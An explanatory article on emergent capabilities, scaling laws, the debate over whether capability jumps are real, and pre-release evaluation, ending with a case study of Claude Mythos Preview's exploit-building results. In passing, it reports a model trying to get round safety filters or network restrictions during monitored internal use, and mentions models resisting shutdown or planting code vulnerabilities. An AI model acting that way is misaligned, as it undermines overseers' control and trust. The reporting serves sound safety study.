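# Emergent capabilities and AI governance: anticipating capability jumps before a model is released

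## Background: how AI models are scaled, tested and released

An emergent capability of an AI model is an ability that larger or later models have but smaller or earlier ones lack, and that extrapolation from those earlier models did not predict. A capability jump is a gain between successive models well above what the earlier trend implied. Both matter for AI governance, meaning the company policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, because a developer can end up with a model that does something dangerous that nobody asked for or thought to guard against. One response is evaluation before deployment, in which the developer or an outside body tests each new model for such abilities. The results influence whether, when and to whom the developer releases it.

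### Parameters, training and loss

Most of the models at issue are large language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that set how strongly the units inside the network influence one another. These numbers start out random. In training, an algorithm runs text through the network, compares the prediction with the token that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. No programmer enters the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the abilities of a new model as "discovered, not designed".

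Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network processes a very large and varied dataset and becomes a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training refines the base model, using less computing and much more human labour. Developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics.

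The usual measure of how well pretraining has gone is the loss, or prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over a sample of text. A loss of 2, using natural logarithms, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 13.5%.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Running one token forward through the network takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many. The total is about 6N operations per token, so training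 compute is C ≈ 6ND. Some laws now use training compute as a trigger for safety duties.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and its training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell along smooth curves, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, so long as data and computing time were not the bottleneck. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that researchers still use:

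L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The five constants come from the fit. As N and D grow, the second and third terms shrink towards zero, but more and more slowly.

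The formula is mainly used to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. With C fixed, a bigger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and that the largest models at the time were too big for the amount of data they were trained on. They checked this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, although, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, many developers now deliberately use far more tokens per parameter because a smaller model costs less to run.

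The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the curve. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter instead of the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. The corrected values (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658) give a ratio of about 20.

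With these values, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between parameters and data, would lower it only to about 1.92, raising the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%. These figures don't show what the models can do. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.03 lower than Gopher's, but it improved on Gopher's results by more than 7% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The formula has no term for exam results. Because loss is an average over every kind of text in the sample, a model can acquire a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, while the average barely changes. According to CSET, text prediction improves smoothly with scale while performance on individual tasks is "more choppy", though researchers dispute how much of the choppiness is real.

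Even forecasts of a model's average loss have limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because their slopes vary with training conditions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula also covers only pretraining, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

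### From trial runs to released weights

A developer can usually train its largest model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues noted, so it starts with small ones. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) follows the common routine: train a grid of small models with different sizes, amounts of data and settings, keep the best result for each pairing of size and data, and fit the scaling law to those results. The developer can run its first safety tests on these trial models and on its previous releases. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues urged developers to test such weaker models and forecast how the planned one would score before starting to train it. Plans are easiest to change at this point, when the developer can still alter the data or the method, or settle for a smaller model.

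During the main training run, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, which testers can examine while training continues. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing snapshots at regular intervals and pausing if the results are bad enough. They also advised against promising customers a release date, since a firm promise makes a pause harder. Developers describe a model's abilities and safeguards in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company generally tests several snapshots and bases its final judgement on both the version it means to release and the trend leading up to it.

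Developers alternate post-training with testing until the model meets its specification. Post-training complicates testing, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may appear unable to carry them out. Anthropic therefore keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. In a test of running harmful influence campaigns, the finished Opus 5 refused the tasks, so testers could measure the model's capability only on the helpful-only version. That version performed well below the level an autonomous campaign would need. Developers then build the model into a system with tools, web access and filters, and Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing it both with and without these additions.

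Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before any public release, and outsiders see little of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. Shevlane and colleagues had already suggested that models might need testing before internal use, giving the example of a coding assistant able to slip subtle vulnerabilities into software. A company can quickly switch off such a model, but the code it has written remains until somebody checks it. Monitoring during internal use also provides evidence about how a model behaves. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

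Developers tend to release models to outsiders in stages. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A developer can also offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms, one of which, Fable, is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

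At general release anyone can use the model, typically through an app or an interface that lets other programs send it requests. The weights stay on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch how people use the model, tighten its filters or withdraw it. But other developers may already have trained their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation, and withdrawing the model does not undo that. Testing continues after release, partly because users discover new ways of getting more out of a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

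Some developers go further and publish the model's weights, which they cannot undo. A hosting site can delete its copy, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them, share them, and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

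### The case for evaluation before deployment

Shevlane and colleagues, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit groups, made an early case for testing at each of these points. They were concerned with extreme risks, meaning tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or similarly grave political disruption. They distinguished two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as hacking, deceiving people, helping with weapons or copying itself onto other computers. An alignment evaluation measures whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by pursuing goals its user never set or by resisting shutdown.

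A model can be dangerous either because a person with bad intentions can use it or because the model itself tends to behave badly. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. They expected tendencies to be harder to test than abilities. A model's answer that it does not mind being shut down, for example, is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Testing of abilities had already begun. Before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the evaluation group ARC Evals tested whether either model could sustain and copy itself without human help.

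Widened to take in benefits as well as harms, the argument rests on four premises:

1. Scaling produces abilities that developers do not foresee.
2. Some of these abilities can do great harm or great good before others adapt.
3. Tests can reveal them in time.
4. Someone will act on the result.

The argument depends on all four premises. If developers could foresee every ability, they could prepare safeguards from the forecast and use tests only to confirm it. If the rest of society could always adapt as fast as models improved, a surprise would be an inconvenience that developers could correct after release. The second premise covers benefits as well as harms because the same ability often leads to both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of finding unknown software flaws, which helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

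In the third premise, "in time" means before the developer takes a step it cannot reverse. That step is publication for a model whose weights will be made public, and it may be the start of staff use for a model that will write the company's own code. The fourth premise concerns people and institutions more than models. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to respond to bad results by delaying or stopping training, restricting access or strengthening security. They thought that in a mature system, a risky training run might first need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

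## What counts as an emergent capability, and whether the jumps are real

Whether scaling produces abilities that developers do not foresee depends partly on the definition of emergence. The word comes from the study of complex systems, where it describes a whole that is hard to understand from its parts. CSET's examples are an ant colony, whose behaviour arises from that of individual ants, and market prices, which arise from many separate dealings. In this broad sense everything a neural network can do is emergent, because programmers specify only its structure and how it learns, so the term is too broad to distinguish the abilities that call for special care.

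Writers on language models usually mean something narrower, but they often merge three claims about an ability:

- It is sharp. Scores stay near zero, or near what guessing would achieve, over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply.
- It is untrained. The developer did not set out to teach it.
- It is unforeseen. Nobody predicted from earlier models that the new one would have it.

An ability can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A developer might train a model on thousands of exam questions and still see its scores jump at a certain size. A skill that nobody meant to teach might improve so steadily that anyone who plotted it could predict the next model's performance.

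It is particularly hard to check that an ability is untrained, because pretraining text contains worked sums, exam papers and computer code, and so may include many examples of a task that no developer chose to teach. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that nobody has conclusively shown that the abilities described as emergent are new and general and do not rest on memorised examples. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute these abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (working out a task from examples in the prompt). CSET notes that scientific definitions of emergence never included the idea that AI systems teach themselves unexpected skills, though the American television programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that some were doing so.

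### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, contrasts a model's loss, which falls predictably with scale, with its specific abilities, which may not follow any visible trend. The paper compares this to the weather. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day, because individual days vary much more than averages do.

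One well-known example of a capability jump is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between those last two sizes, so we can't tell from these figures how steep the rise was. In another case, a set of Google models that write computer programs went from solving 6% of problems to 13% as their size doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters. Their scores had improved very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

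Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it, because a language model accepts any text as input. This kind of surprise can occur without a steep jump in ability. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject.

Four months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Most later work uses this definition. One of the paper's graphs plots each model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems against its training compute. GPT-3's accuracy stays close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rises at about 2×10^22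 FLOP (13 billion parameters). For LaMDA, a family of Google models, it rises at about 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters).

The fivefold difference between the two families matters for any rule that ties an ability to an amount of compute. Wei and colleagues said that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion both did little better than chance, while PaLM, a later Google model, succeeded with 62 billion parameters and less training compute. Better data may have been one reason.

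"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In 2020, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame and that a different design might help. Two years later, Google's PaLM scored above chance with the same basic design, after training with about 2.5×10^24 FLOP.

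Some techniques for using models also help only at large scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only once training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. However, other researchers soon got a similar improvement from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. A method that fails on small models may therefore work on the larger model that the developer releases.

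### The objection that scoring creates the jumps

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a model's chance of getting each token right improves steadily with scale, as the scaling laws for loss suggest. Suppose also that the researcher gives a mark only if every token in the answer is right. If p is the probability that any one token is right and the answer has T tokens, then:

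whole-answer accuracy ≈ p^T = e^(−T × loss)

The loss here is the loss per token on this particular task, or −ln p. Because the number of tokens sits in the exponent, long answers turn small gains per token into large gains in the score. For an answer of 30 tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
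| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the errors, but a researcher who scores only whole answers would see almost no change. Halving the errors again takes the score to 21%, and the next improvement takes it to 74%. A small test makes the effect stronger. A model at 0.80 gets about one answer in 800 completely right, so it would most likely score zero on a 100-question test, and the researcher might conclude that it had no ability at all. The formula treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. When errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are completely right than the formula implies.

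Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when the answer is a single letter. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a simple model in which an underlying score z rises steadily with the logarithm of scale s (z = a log s + b), and the test records a success only once z passes a threshold. The recorded result then jumps from 0 to 1 even though z rises smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers appeared to jump. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer. On this measure the models improved smoothly with size. After generating more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model got more whole answers right than it would by chance.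 Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Jason Wei had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and two methods accounted for more than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases on it. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives a mark only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns to the options, the jumps disappeared.

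The researchers also produced apparent jumps deliberately. Small image networks got steadily better at reconstructing photographs as they grew, but when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. A few jumps would probably also appear by chance, because BIG-Bench offers some 88,000 combinations of at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about ten model families.

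In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they deny having shown that language models cannot have such abilities. Some accounts of the result went further. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, Schaeffer thought it might settle the worry about emergent abilities in larger models. CSET reports that, according to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" the work of Wei and colleagues. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could disguise gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is not a long string of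 tokens.

### Whole answers, and curves drawn afterwards

For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is what matters. A program with a single wrong symbol may not run, and a laboratory procedure with one wrong quantity may fail. CSET points out that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all. If the scoring method reflects what a user needs, a jump in the score is also a jump in usefulness, even if it comes from steady improvement in predicting each token.

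The same is true for an attacker, except that someone who can recognise a working answer can keep trying. With the figures in the table, a model at 0.90 per token has a 4% chance of success on each attempt, but about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. At 0.80, that second chance is about 6%. The rise is still steep, but it comes earlier than it does in a test that allows only one attempt.

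Another difficulty is that researchers drew the smooth curves after seeing the jumps. As CSET points out, Schaeffer and colleagues' alternative measures showed that a forecaster could have predicted the sudden rise in addition scores from gradual progress on individual digits. But they would have needed to think of testing addition, choose a suitable measure, run enough questions on the small models and then extrapolate correctly. A small error in extrapolating per-token accuracy can cause a large error in the predicted score. For a 30-token answer, a forecaster who expected 97% accuracy per token would predict a whole-answer score of 40%, but a model that reached 99% would score 74%.

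Finding the right measure is much harder for the abilities that governments worry about. CSET describes an experiment by RAND, an American research organisation, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with the help of a language model and some without. When the plans were compared, the model did not seem to have helped. There is no obvious equivalent of counting correct digits that researchers could use on small models to predict when such help will become significant.

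Abrupt jumps are only one way a forecast of task performance can fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results on 46 well-known tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores rose suddenly, fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On one test of common-sense questions, scores for one project's models rose and fell irregularly, while scores for another project's models followed a smooth curve.

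### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Some jumps survive a change of scoring method. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were large and early in training or smaller and trained on more text.

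On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exams and two versions of a set of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to climb. Du and colleagues proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. If L is the loss, η the threshold and f a function that increases as loss falls, then, counting a guesser's score as zero:

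score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

This explains why an ability can seem to require a minimum model size. With a fixed amount of training data, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants. The loss drops below η only once N exceeds N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). Models smaller than this can have quite different losses and still all score zero.

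Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring method caused the thresholds. On the two sets of exams, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct option. This is a continuous measure, but it also began to improve only below a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they explained that a model can improve this score without learning any answers, just by becoming less confident in its guesses. With four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it all the probability scores 1.5 on average, while a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, where lower is better. Models with a loss above the threshold scored no better than 0.75. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weaker evidence that an ability grew gradually.

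The evidence has gaps. Du and colleagues marked the mathematical problems only by exact match, not with the smoother measures. The exam results may partly reflect models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions at all, although a multiple-choice reading comprehension test showed no threshold. Du and colleagues thought the exams' difficulty explained the difference. The value of 2.2 applies only to their own text and way of splitting it into tokens, so it cannot be compared with the losses of about 2.00 and 1.97 that the corrected scaling law gives for Gopher and Chinchilla.

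*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) found that whether a model of a given size shows a capability depends partly on chance. Researchers normally train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The proportion of models that mostly succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would usually get the more common result, and so would see a jump when success became more common than failure.

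The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure based on loss. They found something similar in real language models. They took Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced part of the final layers with random values and continued training on a mixture of news and exam questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. With 10% exam questions, some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they could not follow the multiple-choice format, while others reached the 25% expected from guessing or did better. All the copies of a model three times as large scored around 25% or higher. Following the format is a narrower skill than anything a safety test measures, but the result shows that one small model's failure is weak evidence that models of that size cannot do a task. A developer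 who trains its largest model only once also sees only one of a range of possible results.

Research in 2026 has begun to show what changes inside a model when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a set of open models with snapshots saved throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a single training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next.

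The rise coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Certain attention units had spread their weight almost evenly over the text, but after the rise some concentrated on the previous token and others on the token to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred these patterns from the later snapshot into the earlier one, the earlier model made up most of the difference in performance. The jump therefore had a cause inside the network and was not just a product of how the answers were scored.

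*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. The experiments described here used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and those that varied the random seed used far smaller ones, because training a frontier model dozens of times would cost too much. The experiments show that real jumps can happen, but it is much less certain how often they happen in the largest current models.

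### A stricter standard

Krakauer and colleagues, who work on complex systems, think that surprise and abruptness are not enough to make something emergent. In physics, emergence means that a simpler description becomes possible at a larger scale. An engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule, and this does not require a sudden change. By analogy, a language model would have an emergent capability only if it succeeded at a task by using a new and simpler internal representation that lets researchers explain its behaviour without following every parameter.

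They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- The system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into an organisation of that kind.
- The model compresses information and makes use of the compressed version.
- It finds new basic elements from which it can build up many patterns.
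- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

OthelloGPT shows how hard the standard is to meet. Researchers trained this small model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which seemed to be the kind of compact model Krakauer and colleagues have in mind. A later study described OthelloGPT as a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues consider it weakly supported that the model used its board representation to choose moves. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues studied come closer in one respect, because transferring them changed what the model could do, but the tasks were very simple.

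This standard is a poor guide to release decisions, though it is sensible for scientists who want to know whether language models resemble other complex systems. Krakauer and colleagues compare language models to calculators, which are highly capable without being intelligent. A model that found flaws in banking software through thousands of unrelated rules of thumb would fail their test for emergence but could still do serious damage. A regulator who waited for proof of a new internal representation would also face a delay, because researchers do not yet understand neural networks well enough to provide it.

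### Which meaning matters for governance

A developer deciding on safeguards mainly needs to know whether an ability is unforeseen. Whether the company meant to teach it matters little. A model deliberately trained to be good at hacking needs safeguards as much as one that picked up the skill from general text, and the deliberate training at least gives the company a reason to look for the skill. Comparing the importance of foresight and sharpness is harder, because the debate over whether emergent abilities are a mirage has mostly been about sharpness.

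An ability can grow smoothly without anyone foreseeing it. Ganguli and colleagues found a harmless example when they used general language models to recommend products, which people rarely did at the time. To their surprise, larger models did this better, even with very little training data for the task. If the ability were instead giving useful advice on growing a pathogen, and it improved by a similar amount in each of five generations of models, its graph would show no jump. But if nobody drew that graph until after the fifth model was released, the safeguards would be just as late as if the ability had appeared overnight. The smooth trends that Schaeffer and colleagues describe would not prevent this, because they are useful only if someone is measuring the ability. Smoothness does help once someone has noticed the ability, since researchers can test the older models and estimate what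 the next one will do.

A sharp jump in ability is easier to handle if the developer foresaw it. Suppose a company has found, as Du and colleagues did, that scores on a certain kind of problem begin to rise at a particular loss, and it predicts from its scaling law that the next model will pass that point. The score will jump, but the company can have its filters and security ready before training ends, and use the test to check its forecast. This would be a capability jump but not an emergent capability. The sharpness still matters because a small forecasting error can have a large effect. In the 30-token example, being wrong by two percentage points per token meant expecting a success rate of 40% and getting 74%. When progress is this steep, a developer needs either a more accurate forecast or safeguards that are ready earlier.

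So the case for testing before release depends on how often developers fail to predict abilities, whether or not those abilities appear discontinuously. How often they fail is partly a question about forecasting methods. Even when a company expects an ability, it may surprise the regulator, the makers of software the model can attack, and the hospitals that run that software. Some forecasts are also right about the ability but wrong about the date, which may leave defenders too little time. To find out later whether an ability was foreseen, and by whom, a developer would have to write down before training what it expects the model to be able to do, and how well. Without that record, anyone can fit a smooth curve to the results afterwards and call them predictable.

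## How a capability jump leads to harm or benefit

The second premise is that some new abilities can do great harm or great good before others adapt. Most of the evidence on this comes from computer security, and much of it concerns one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced this general-purpose language model on 7 April 2026 but decided not to offer it to the public because it was so good at breaking into software.

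### How an ability turns into an effect

Many harmful tasks are long chains of steps. Taking over a company's network, for example, requires dozens of steps on many machines. Until a model can finish the whole task, the attacker still needs a specialist to do the rest. If a model has the same independent chance p of completing each of n steps, its chance of finishing is p^n, the same formula that makes scores for long answers appear to jump. For a 32-step attack, raising p from 0.90 to 0.97 raises the chance of finishing from about 3% to 38%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent and a model can often retry one that fails.

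The ability then spreads by copying. A human expert takes years to train and can do only so much work in a day. When a developer releases a model, every customer gets the same skill at once and can run many copies of the model.

Defenders move more slowly. Someone has to find a flaw, confirm it is real and write a fix, called a patch, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, for about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update.

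The adaptation gap is the time between the date when attackers can use a new ability (T_a) and the date when defenders have adjusted to it (T_d):

adaptation gap = T_d − T_a

If the gap is negative, the defenders were ready first. T_a is the earliest date on which the developer releases the model without effective safeguards, somebody steals its weights, or another developer publishes the weights of a similar model. A developer can postpone its release and guard its weights, but it cannot control what its rivals publish. T_d comes sooner if defenders can use the model before attackers do. It comes later if the software is old, if volunteers maintain it, or if its users seldom install updates. Each organisation has its own T_d, so a bank may close its gap in weeks while a small hospital remains exposed for years.

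### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic says it did not set out to teach the model to hack. Its security researchers, quoted in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), called the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes slightly further, reporting that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Outsiders can't check either claim, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training data. The explanation is plausible, since understanding exactly what a program does makes it easier to see where it goes wrong. If it is right, leaving hacking out of the training won't be enough to keep a very good programming model from gaining this ability.

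Mythos Preview's improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, varied widely between tests. Of the three results below, one comes from Anthropic's system card and two come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's security research site about two harder tests published after the model's announcement. An exploit is a working way of using a flaw to make software do something it should not allow.

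| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 67% of 1,507 | 83% of 1,507 |
| ExploitGym | Build a working exploit for a known flaw within two hours | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench | Take full control of the program that runs web pages' code in browsers such as Chrome | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

Opus 4.6 could usually reproduce a flaw that someone had described to it, but it could seldom exploit one. The ExploitGym runs had standard security protections switched off, and Anthropic tested both models itself. ExploitBench left more of the protections on, and its academic authors checked the results. Anthropic saw a similar contrast with the Firefox browser, where Mythos Preview reliably exploited four flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited only one, unreliably. That test also left out some of the browser's defences.

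In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure that the model was a large advance in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at this and researchers had no public test hard enough to measure the difference.

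The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, which it reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model has to link many steps together. This range, called The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Over ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its attempts.

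It failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. AISI later received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners the newer version, so AISI's first results understated the capability of the model those partners had.

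Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but couldn't say how it would do against good defences.

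### Restricted release and Project Glasswing

Anthropic said it withheld the model from general release mainly because of these skills. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, did not require this. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

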